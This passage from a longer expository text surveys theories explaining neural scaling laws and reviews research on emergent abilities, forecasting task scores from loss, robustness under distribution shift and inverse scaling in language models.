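Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea to model size. They suppose that predicting text depends on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the kth quantum is used with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), a model with the first n quanta has a reducible loss proportional to n^−a.

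The exponents for the different resources follow from how each one limits n:

- If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the exponent for parameters is a.
- If a model needs a certain number of relevant examples to learn a quantum, the exponent for data is a/(1+a), as in Hutter's derivation.
- If rarer quanta take proportionally more training steps to learn, the exponent for steps in a single pass is also a/(1+a).

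Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input contained 100 random bits and a marker for one subtask, and the subtask determined which three bits mattered. The network had to classify the sum of those three bits as odd or even. The researchers set the subtask frequencies so that a = 0.4, so the predicted exponents were 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data and steps. The average loss of small networks roughly followed these power laws, though the results for parameters were noisier. The loss on any single subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly. Averaging over hundreds of these drops at different times produced the smooth curve.

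The evidence from language models was less clear-cut. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models. On some tokens the loss fell at one model size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that most predictions depend on many quanta, though they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

They also looked for the quanta directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they computed the gradient, the change to the parameters that would improve the prediction fastest. Then they grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model predicts them in similar ways. One group consisted of numbers that continued a sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, while the measured scaling with model size implied 1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the two are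 compatible, but many other values would be too. The 1.08 also came from a fit without a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues found that adding one nearly doubles the exponent for model size, which would raise the expected exponent for group size to about 1.16.

Comparing the two main exponents gives a sharper test. If the exponent for parameters is a, the exponent for data should be a/(1+a), which is always smaller. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the exponent for parameters is 0.348, so the exponent for data should be 0.26, but it is 0.37. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076 for parameters, which should give 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. The data exponent is larger in both cases, so at least one assumption must be wrong. A likely one, according to Michaud and colleagues, is that extra parameters only add room for more quanta, whereas real large networks also learn more from each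 example.

They also treat the quanta as independent, although many skills build on others. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's separate patterns with artificial data generated by several levels of nested rules. Deep convolutional networks trained on such data had an S-shaped learning curve, so nested structure alone need not produce a power law. The networks improved little until the number of examples neared a threshold, then improved quickly. This threshold grows exponentially with the number of levels.

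### Finer approximations to a smooth function

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat learning as approximating a smooth function, not as acquiring separate patterns. If we approximate a curve with short straight segments, doubling the number of segments halves their length and cuts their gap from the curve to about a quarter. A loss proportional to the square of that gap falls by a factor of about 16.

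With d input dimensions, halving the size of the pieces in every direction takes 2^d times as many pieces, and the loss still falls by a factor of 16. If the number of pieces is proportional to the number of parameters N, then

reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d).

Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the neurons used in AlexNet, compute piecewise linear functions. Cross-entropy behaves like a squared error when predictions are close to the best possible ones.

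The dimension d is the number of independent ways in which the features relevant to the task can vary, not the number of pixels in an image. The data manifold is the set of all possible combinations of those features. With d = 8 the exponent is 0.5, and with d = 40 it is 0.1. High-dimensional data is slow to learn because a slightly finer approximation takes many more parameters.

To measure d, Sharma and Kaplan recorded the outputs of a network's last hidden layer for thousands of inputs and treated the outputs for each input as a point. They compared the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest for a fraction 2^−d of the points, which is a quarter when d = 2 and about one in a thousand when d = 10.

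The theory worked well on artificial data. Sharma and Kaplan trained networks of various sizes to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and the measured dimension was close to 4 divided by the exponent. They also used the sum of two random networks as a target, one with three inputs and one with six. The exponent matched the dimension of the larger part, not the total, because a network can approximate the two parts separately, so they treat 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent.

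Small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 also fitted the prediction well. Other researchers had measured an exponent of about 0.5 and a dimension of about 8 for stronger networks on the same images, and these values fit the prediction too.

The theory fitted language much less well. In a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, the measured dimension was at least 90, which implies an exponent of about 0.044 or less, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.076. The theory sets only a lower bound on the exponent, so it allows the higher figure but predicts little here. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 makes the mismatch worse, because it corresponds to only 11 or 12 dimensions. The measurement method is unreliable above about 20 dimensions and usually gives too low a figure, so better measurements might widen the gap. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, the dimension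 was only about 7, which suggests that no single number describes the structure of text.

Sharma and Kaplan assumed unlimited data, and Bahri and colleagues extended their argument to limited data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). If D examples are scattered over d dimensions, the distance from a new example to its nearest neighbour shrinks as D^(−1/d). A network that fills in the gaps between its examples should therefore improve with data at about the same rate as with parameters. Sharma and Kaplan note that the measured exponents for the two are often similar, though the data exponent is usually slightly larger. This pattern fits the geometric account better than the quantisation model.

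Barkeshli and colleagues object that text consists of discrete tokens and has no obvious manifold. A network turns tokens into continuous internal values, and Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension from these values, but nobody has shown that the values form the kind of smooth surface the theory needs.

### More concepts than dimensions

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore looked for the cause in the network instead of the data. At each position in a text, a transformer layer passes on a list of m numbers, where m is the network's width. We can picture a concept, such as "French" or "plural", as a direction in a space with m dimensions. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another, but a language model represents far more concepts than that, so some directions have to overlap, which is called superposition.

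Overlap causes interference, because activating one concept also weakly activates others. For two random directions in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m. Doubling the width m therefore halves the interference, and the loss from interference falls as 1/m. In this account, how often each concept occurs affects the coefficient of the power law but not its exponent.

Liu and Gore combine this with two other mechanisms. Transformer layers seem to make similar small corrections whose errors average out, so a second part of the loss falls as one over the number of layers. A third part comes from unfinished training. Softmax turns the network's outputs into probabilities, and its gradients shrink as the probabilities of the correct tokens approach 1. This slows learning, so the third part falls as one over the cube root of training time, with each step weighted by its learning rate.

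These mechanisms explain why Liu and Gore expect exponents of 1/3. A transformer has about 12 × width² × layers parameters, so doubling both width and depth gives eight times as many parameters. It also halves both errors that depend on size, so the exponent for parameters is 1/3. In a single pass through the data, the number of tokens grows roughly in proportion to training time, so the exponent for data is also 1/3. At the compute-optimal model size, half of the reducible loss comes from unfinished training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth.

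The evidence is strongest for training time. Liu and Gore fitted the exponent freely for four Pythia models and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The Pythia family has too few sizes to test the claims about width and depth well, and the Chinchilla data supports those claims only through a fit with several adjustable constants. An exponent of one third also isn't enough by itself to identify the mechanism, since the geometric account gives the same number if d = 12.

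### Predicting the exponent from the text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted the data exponent from measurements of the text. The prediction rests on the idea that a model can use a token n places back only if it has enough training text to detect how tokens at that distance are related. With more text, the model can use tokens further back, which reduces its uncertainty about the next one.

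They measured two properties of the text:

- **Correlation between tokens.** For every pair of tokens, they compared how often the two occur n places apart with how often this would happen by chance. The strength of the relationship falls with distance as n^−β.
- **Uncertainty about the next token.** The average uncertainty, or entropy, given the previous n tokens falls towards its floor as n^−γ.

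Here β describes the text and is not the data exponent in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

In a sample of D tokens, chance variation in the correlations has a size of about 1/√D. A real correlation at distance n stands out only if n^−β is larger than this. The greatest usable distance, n*, therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)). If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its remaining reducible loss is proportional to n*^−γ, which gives

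reducible loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Most of their networks were GPT-2-style transformers with about 98 million parameters. They also trained larger ones, up to 600 million parameters on WikiText, to check that model size was not limiting the results.

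| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted data exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, first 5 points of the learning curve | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured, longest stretch fitted | 0.149–0.175 (12 points) | 0.147–0.161 (8 points) |
| Increase in usable distance from ten times the data | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
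| Reducible loss removed by ten times the data | 35% | 28% |

The last two rows follow from the formula. The formula agrees well with the measurements, though on TinyStories the measured exponent drifts downwards as the fit includes more data. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the usable distance approaches the length of the model's context.

The theory also predicts how the learning curves for different context lengths are related. Curves for predictions based on different numbers of previous tokens, n, differ widely, but they should coincide after multiplying the loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of data by n^(2β). The curves for the GPT-2-style models nearly coincided on both datasets. LLaMA-style models, which follow a newer design from Meta, had a data exponent compatible with the prediction on TinyStories, but their curves coincided best with β at about 0.65,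 well outside the measured range of 0.82 to 0.94.

The formula has no constants fitted to the learning curve, but estimating γ relies on language models. Counting every possible context of n tokens would take an impossible amount of text, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated the entropy from the losses of trained models. They measured how one model's loss falls with context and used that to predict how the loss falls with data, so the method isn't circular. Different designs, including a non-transformer network and a method based on counting sequences, gave similar results. For WikiText, however, the central estimate of γ is based on only three points.

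The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use a relationship once it can detect one. If this learning were slow, it would set the exponent instead. On TinyStories, learning was fast enough at the distances the researchers checked, which went up to 12 tokens. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for n-gram tables like those of Brants and colleagues, because the number of possible contexts grows too quickly with length.

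In these experiments the usable distance reached only a few tens of tokens. Liu and Gore argue that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 match the early part of language-model training, and that the loss later falls faster, with an exponent near one third. They suggest that each theory may be right for one stage. The statistics of the text would matter while the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and softmax would determine how fast the loss falls once the predictions are concentrated on a few.

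Part of the disagreement may come from how the curves were fitted. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted their learning curves as straight lines on logarithmic axes without subtracting a floor, which makes the exponents smaller. Their prediction and measurement can still be compared with each other, but neither can be compared directly with the refitted Chinchilla value.

### Power laws from random walks

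If power laws in the data cause the power laws in the loss, data without them should give a different kind of loss curve. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this with random walks on a graph, which is a set of points joined by connections. Their graph had 8,192 points and about 53,000 connections between random pairs, so each point had 13 neighbours on average. A walk moves to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step, and the sequence of points serves as the text. All the points appear about equally often, and the correlation between two points in a walk falls exponentially with the number of steps between them.

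The loss of two-layer transformers trained to predict the next point fell as a power law in both model size and dataset size, even though the data had no power-law structure. This rules out the claim that neural networks follow power laws only when their data does. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the statistics of language make the exponents for language models small.

A program that just counted how often each point follows another would have a reducible loss that falls as 1/D, so a power law in the amount of data is unsurprising here. The transformers improved more slowly than this, with a data exponent of 0.75, but much faster than language models do. None of the theories based on the data explains this exponent, or why there was also a power law in model size.

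Barkeshli and colleagues then put power laws into the data by using a graph of the same size in which a few points have very many connections, so that some points turn up far more often than others. The results were similar, though the power-law fit for model size was slightly worse. This is only limited evidence against the long-tail account, because Hutter's derivation needs an endless supply of new patterns, and a graph with 49,000 connections has only 98,000 possible steps to learn.

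They also trained the same kind of network on text of increasing complexity. The simplest was bigram text, in which each token depends only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from real web pages. They then used text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and finally the web pages themselves.

| Training text | Estimated loss floor | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
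|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram text | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The floor falls with each row because more of the preceding text helps to predict the next token. Most of the change in the exponent for model size comes between the first two rows, where the text begins to depend on more than one previous token.

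This is a problem for the superposition account. The networks in all four rows had the same design and vocabulary, so their parameter counts depend on width in the same way. If the loss fell as one over the width on both bigram text and web pages, the two exponents for model size would be about equal, but one is twice the other. Again, though, two-layer networks may be too small for a fair test.

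Barkeshli and colleagues don't offer a complete theory, but they suggest that power laws might develop in a network's internal activity even when the data has none, or that larger networks might be easier to train. With the amount of data fixed, a larger network reaches a given loss in fewer steps. Small networks may therefore be able to represent better solutions than training finds. If so, a better training method for each size could weaken or even remove the power law in model size. The researchers' random-walk results also depended more on a careful search for training settings than their language results did.

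### Which observations would separate the theories

The theories don't all cover the same resources, so some of them could be true together.

| Account | Resources covered | What sets the exponent | Size and data exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tail | Data | Frequencies of patterns | No prediction for size |
| Quanta | Parameters, data, steps | Frequencies of skills | Data exponent smaller |
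| Geometry | Parameters, later data | Dimension of the data | About equal |
| Superposition, with the depth and softmax mechanisms | Width, depth, training time | The network and its loss function | Both one third |
| Correlation and entropy | Data | Statistics of the text | No prediction for size |

The most direct test is to change the text and keep the network the same. A change in the exponent would support the theories based on data, while a change in only the coefficients would support Liu and Gore. Cagnetta and colleagues' results on two datasets already suggest that the exponent changes, because the measured ranges for the first five points don't overlap. However, the experiments were small, and the two datasets may have different floors, which would affect fits that leave the floor out.

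Shuffling the order of the sentences in a corpus would help distinguish the long-tail account from the one based on correlation and entropy. Shuffling leaves the frequency of every word unchanged but destroys most relationships between distant tokens. If distant relationships drive the improvement, the learning curve should level off early, once the model has learned to use everything within a sentence. If the improvement comes mainly from rare words and phrases, the curve should keep its shape.

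Training on repeated text is another way to test these explanations. In Hutter's model, a second copy of an example contains nothing new, so only unique text reduces the error. Liu and Gore argue that pretraining is limited by the number of training steps rather than the amount of unique text, and that further passes over a large and varied enough dataset could keep lowering the loss.

### The theories and the image networks of the 2010s

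Of these theories, the geometric account suits images best. Brightness, position and angle vary smoothly, and researchers have checked only this theory's exponent against a measured property of real images. However, the theory assumes unlimited data, while AlexNet reused its training pictures many times. Even the smallest networks that Sharma and Kaplan trained on CIFAR-10 had a gap between training and test loss. The version for limited data is closer to how image researchers worked. In that version, Hestness and colleagues' exponent of 0.35 for image loss would correspond to about 11 dimensions, though nobody measured the dimension of their data.

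The long-tail account could apply to images too, but the rare patterns would have to lie within categories, such as unusual poses or a breed of dog that seldom appears, because the categories in Hestness and colleagues' experiments were about equally common. An exponent of 0.35 would need a = 0.54, which Hutter's theory allows but doesn't predict.

Superposition seems less necessary in the image networks of the early 2010s. AlexNet's last hidden layer had 4,096 neurons to separate 1,000 categories, so each category could have had its own direction. The smallest GPT-2 model has a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so some tokens' directions must overlap. The earlier layers of an image network may still represent more visual features than they have dimensions. The argument about depth rests on observations of transformers and may not apply to convolutional networks.

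Cagnetta and colleagues' formula doesn't apply to an image classifier, because the network receives the whole picture at once and predicts a single label. But they think convolutional networks trained on text might have the same exponents as transformers. Because they apply the same filters at every position, convolutional networks learned from fewer examples than transformers on some artificial data with nested rules.

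## How lower loss becomes skill on new tasks and unfamiliar inputs

People want models to answer questions, write programs and cope with inputs unlike their training data, not just predict text. Lower loss usually improves all of these abilities, but the gains are much less regular than the fall in loss. They also depend on how varied the training data is, not only on how much of it there is.

### What a good prediction requires

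Some tokens are hard to predict without a particular skill. To predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to match the verb to "keys" and not to the nearer word "cabinet". To continue "The capital of Peru is", it has to know the capital. To continue "17 × 46 =", it has to have memorised the answer or learned a way to multiply. A model can't store its whole corpus, so learning a method that works for many passages lowers the loss more than memorising a few of them. The method may not be the one a person would use.

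A model can learn a skill that matters a great deal to users while its average loss barely changes. Suppose the answers to arithmetic problems make up one token in 10,000, and training raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to nearly 100%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.6, but the average loss falls by only 0.0005. That is about a fortieth of the random variation between Kaplan and colleagues' runs, so the improvement could be invisible on the loss curve.

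### Doing a task from examples in the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a pretrained model to each task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. In few-shot learning, the user instead puts a few examples in the prompt, and the model's parameters don't change. A prompt in *Agentic Large Language Models* lists English words with their French translations and ends with "cheese", which a capable model should follow with "fromage". This is ordinary next-token prediction. Pretraining text includes glossaries, quizzes and tables, where earlier entries help to predict later ones, so a model can lower its loss by learning to use such patterns.

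Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, traced how this works in a simple case. The prompt counts from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model should continue with 9. A transformer layer has several attention heads, each taking information from its own selection of earlier tokens. One head reads the token just before each position, so the network can record that the first 9 followed an 8. Another head uses this record to find that 9 and copy it.

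To test whether the model had failed because it lacked such patterns, the researchers took two neighbouring checkpoints from one training run. Only the later one could do the task. When they imposed its attention patterns on up to 16 heads of the earlier checkpoint, they recovered most of the performance. Translation needs more than copying, but like copying, it depends on finding the relevant parts of the prompt.

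*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* compared eight GPT-3 models in 2020, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. Each model received an instruction with no examples, with one, or with as many as fitted into its context of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. Over 42 benchmarks, average accuracy without examples rose steadily with model size, and accuracy with many examples rose faster. Larger models thus gained more from the same examples. The largest model scored as follows:

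| Test | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge (accuracy) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| CoQA, questions about a passage (F1 score) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |

GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had scored 55 on CoQA. GPT-3's few-shot score on TriviaQA matched or beat those of the best models that were trained specifically for the task and also could not look anything up. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests, including ANLI, which measures whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. Some test questions had appeared on the web pages used for training, though the researchers found that this made little difference to most scores.

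They left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompts or recognised tasks it had already met in training.

### New tasks and the variety of training tasks

To separate learning from recognition, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used tasks they could count. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. An example consisted of eight random numbers, x, and a result,

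y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise.

A prompt contained up to 16 examples that shared the same w, and a transformer had to predict each y from the examples before it. The researchers trained the transformer on a fixed set of tasks but drew new values of x and new noise every time, so it never processed the same sequence twice.

They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The first averages only the training tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples in the prompt, and no predictor can do better on the training tasks. The second, ridge regression, allows w to be any list of numbers and is the best possible predictor for new tasks.

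With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the predictor that considers only those tasks, and it did badly on new ones. With many more, it came close to ridge regression. The researchers then kept the number of tasks fixed and added more sequences for each one. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra data made the transformer specialise further in its training tasks, while above it the extra data brought the transformer closer to ridge regression. More data could therefore help or hinder generalisation, depending on how many tasks it covered.

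Lower training loss and larger models did not always help with new tasks. Above the threshold, the transformer did slightly worse on its training tasks than the specialist predictor would have. Matching that predictor would have given it the lowest possible training loss but made it worse at new tasks. Larger networks needed more training tasks to cross the threshold. A small transformer crossed it at about 2,900 training tasks, perhaps because it had less room to represent each task separately.

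These were small networks solving one kind of equation. Web text has no countable list of tasks, so we can't apply the threshold to real language models. Still, the result suggests that a huge corpus of very similar documents would be a poor substitute for a varied one.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of mostly three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose sharply only at 68 billion. On the exam questions in MMLU, Chinchilla did better than guessing with a quarter of the parameters that Gopher needed, so the number of parameters alone does not determine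 when an ability appears.

A model's failure at a task could be a poor guide to whether a larger model would succeed. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters with no major change to either.

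Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns the point with probability p^10. The table below assumes that the loss per token on the task halves with each tenfold increase in model size, and that p = e^(−loss).

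| Parameters | Loss per token | Each token right | Average wrong tokens | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

On a test of 100 questions, the two smallest models would almost certainly score zero, and the ability would seem to appear between 1 and 10 billion parameters, even though the loss follows the same power law throughout.

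Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted how many tokens were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. Finally, they made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method, though they knew of no earlier reports of emergent abilities in such networks.

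Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell even among small models that still scored near chance. But they thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right.

Later work gives more evidence that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU by the probability they gave to the correct choice, a measure that can rise gradually. Even so, performance stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, then improved. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined small models that differed only in their random starting point. Their results on addition problems fell into separate clusters, even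 under a continuous score.

Baherwani and colleagues found the same randomness within training runs. They used ten copies of each Pythia model size from 14 to 410 million parameters. All ten learned the counting task at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller copies never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In a single run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation can't account for this jump, because the answer was one token long and the measure was continuous.

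The two sides are partly describing different things. A single network can learn a narrow skill abruptly while the average over many skills improves smoothly, as in Michaud and colleagues' artificial task. All-or-nothing scoring also makes some smooth improvements look abrupt, but it can be a suitable measure for tasks like programming, where one wrong token may stop the program from running.

### Predicting task scores from the loss

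Task scores often don't follow the loss in a simple way, which makes them harder to forecast from small models. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' study. Only 18 of them (39%) improved predictably, meaning that the scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. On the rest, scores were noisy, jumped, showed no trend, changed direction or got worse. Gadre and colleagues' formula predicts an average score across tasks, which can change predictably even when many of the individual scores do not.

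The choice of held-out text mattered too. Lourie and colleagues used a test of conversational question answering to compare models trained on one of two web corpora, C4 or RedPajama. The RedPajama models seemed to score higher at the same loss when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to score higher when it was measured on computer code.

Experimental details could also change the shape of a curve. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used more answer choices, among other differences. A yes-or-no reading test showed no trend in one set of models, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range. The 39% therefore reflects current methods on these tasks, and better experiments might raise it.

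Researchers have since tried to improve the forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict scores from the losses on individual tokens, because averaging those losses discards too much information. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than the typical score, because post-training can change scores a lot without changing that compute. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that nobody had tested the earlier forecasting methods on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

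Poor tuning may explain some of the irregularity. In October 2026, Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters in *Small-Scale Experiments*. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they found no scaling law even for the pretraining loss, but with 256 they found an accurate one. Any such errors in predicting loss carry over to forecasts of task scores, which also have errors of their own.

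### Familiar and shifted data

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on slightly unfamiliar inputs. They built a new ImageNet test set by collecting 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and having workers label them by the original procedure. Every classifier they tested did worse on the new images than on the original ones.

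| Classifier | Accuracy on the original test images | Accuracy on the new images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet, the best on the original images | 82.9% | 72.2% |

The classifiers' ranking hardly changed on the new images, and each point of accuracy gained on the original images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. This is evidence against the explanation that researchers had spent years choosing designs that happened to suit the original test images, because the newest classifiers should then have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered almost exactly the original accuracies. The progress since AlexNet was real, but a small change in how people selected the photographs lowered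 even the best classifier's accuracy by almost 11 points.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same regularity under larger shifts, such as satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data, after stretching both axes near 0% and 100%. On many pairs of datasets, the models fell close to a straight line. Models trained on anywhere from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 stayed close to the same line. More data of the same kind therefore improved accuracy on the shifted images by an amount that could be predicted from accuracy on familiar ones.

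The relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can break down. Models that were 95% accurate on breast tissue slides from the hospitals in their training data ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on shifted data.

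OpenAI's 2021 image model CLIP, which learned to match images from the web with their captions, held up much better under such shifts than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested the possible reasons separately and found that robustness depended mostly on which images the model had trained on. It ruled out the number of images, the use of language and the matching objective as the main cause. Captions still helped indirectly, because they made it easy to assemble a large and varied training set without paying people to label it.

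Language models follow a similar pattern. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used over 6,000 checkpoints to relate loss on general web text to loss on the correct answers to test questions. For a given training corpus, the points lay close to one curve. Changing the model's size, context length or training settings hardly moved the curve, and replacing the transformer with Mamba, a design that processes text recurrently, had little effect either. Changing the corpus moved the curve substantially.

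A better design can thus reach a low loss with less compute, but the corpus largely determines how useful that loss is for other tasks. The curves were regular partly because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss rather than accuracy. On one set of science questions, Mamba's loss followed the curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance. The rule also has exceptions, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites earlier work in which models with almost the same loss differed substantially in their performance on other tasks.

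### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In some cases a lower loss can itself cause mistakes. McKenzie (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, described 11 datasets, collected through a public contest, on which larger models did worse. The paper suggests four causes, illustrated here with invented examples:

- Familiar text can override an instruction. Asked to repeat a famous quotation with one word changed, a model may give the original.
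- A model can imitate bad patterns in its training data, such as a common misconception.
- An easy task can distract from a harder one in the same question.
- Correct examples can mislead. If every sensible bet in the prompt also happened to win, a model may judge the next bet by its result instead of its odds.

Familiar quotations and misconceptions are common on the web, so a model that predicts web text better may assign them a higher probability. The training objective then favours the wrong answer, and scaling up makes the problem worse.

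These trends did not always last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on the same 11 tasks and found that performance recovered on six of them. With one worked example in the prompt, performance on every task either recovered in the largest models or stayed flat.

Larger models still do worse than smaller ones on some problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found this on 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in each of several benchmarks, or 115 problems in all. On these, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68%, while those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41–54%. The researchers chose these problems because the larger models did worse on them, which exaggerates the difference. But the pattern also appeared within separate model families, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. More computation at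 answer time can also reduce accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes specially constructed tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer.

### Sutskever's comparison with people

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, made a more general criticism in a November 2025 interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. He also argued that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining and knows much less than a model, but understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

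People don't start learning from nothing, because evolution has already shaped their brains. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement, but doubts that it explains mathematics and programming, which people learn quickly and reliably even though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people may have a better way of learning than models do. However, he doesn't measure the difference, and an ability that evolved for other purposes could also help with mathematics.

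Sutskever's other evidence is that models do very well on difficult tests but can fail at ordinary work. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and has a less successful career than one who practised for 100. This is weaker evidence about pretraining. It describes the models of 2025, and Sutskever himself suggests that reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused and that companies may choose training tasks that resemble the tests.

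Few-shot learning partly answers the claim that models need too many examples, because a model can learn efficiently from its prompt even when its pretraining was very inefficient. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, a transformer trained on enough tasks made nearly the best possible predictions for a new task from at most 16 examples, so a person could hardly have done better. But it first had to train on 128 million sequences.

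Learning from examples in a prompt does not change a model's parameters, so the model loses what it learned once the examples are no longer in the context. People keep what they learn and build on it, and Sutskever regards this continual learning as central to human ability. A fair comparison would give people and models the same unfamiliar task and the same few examples, then test them again later on related tasks.

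## What happens when the same text is used many times

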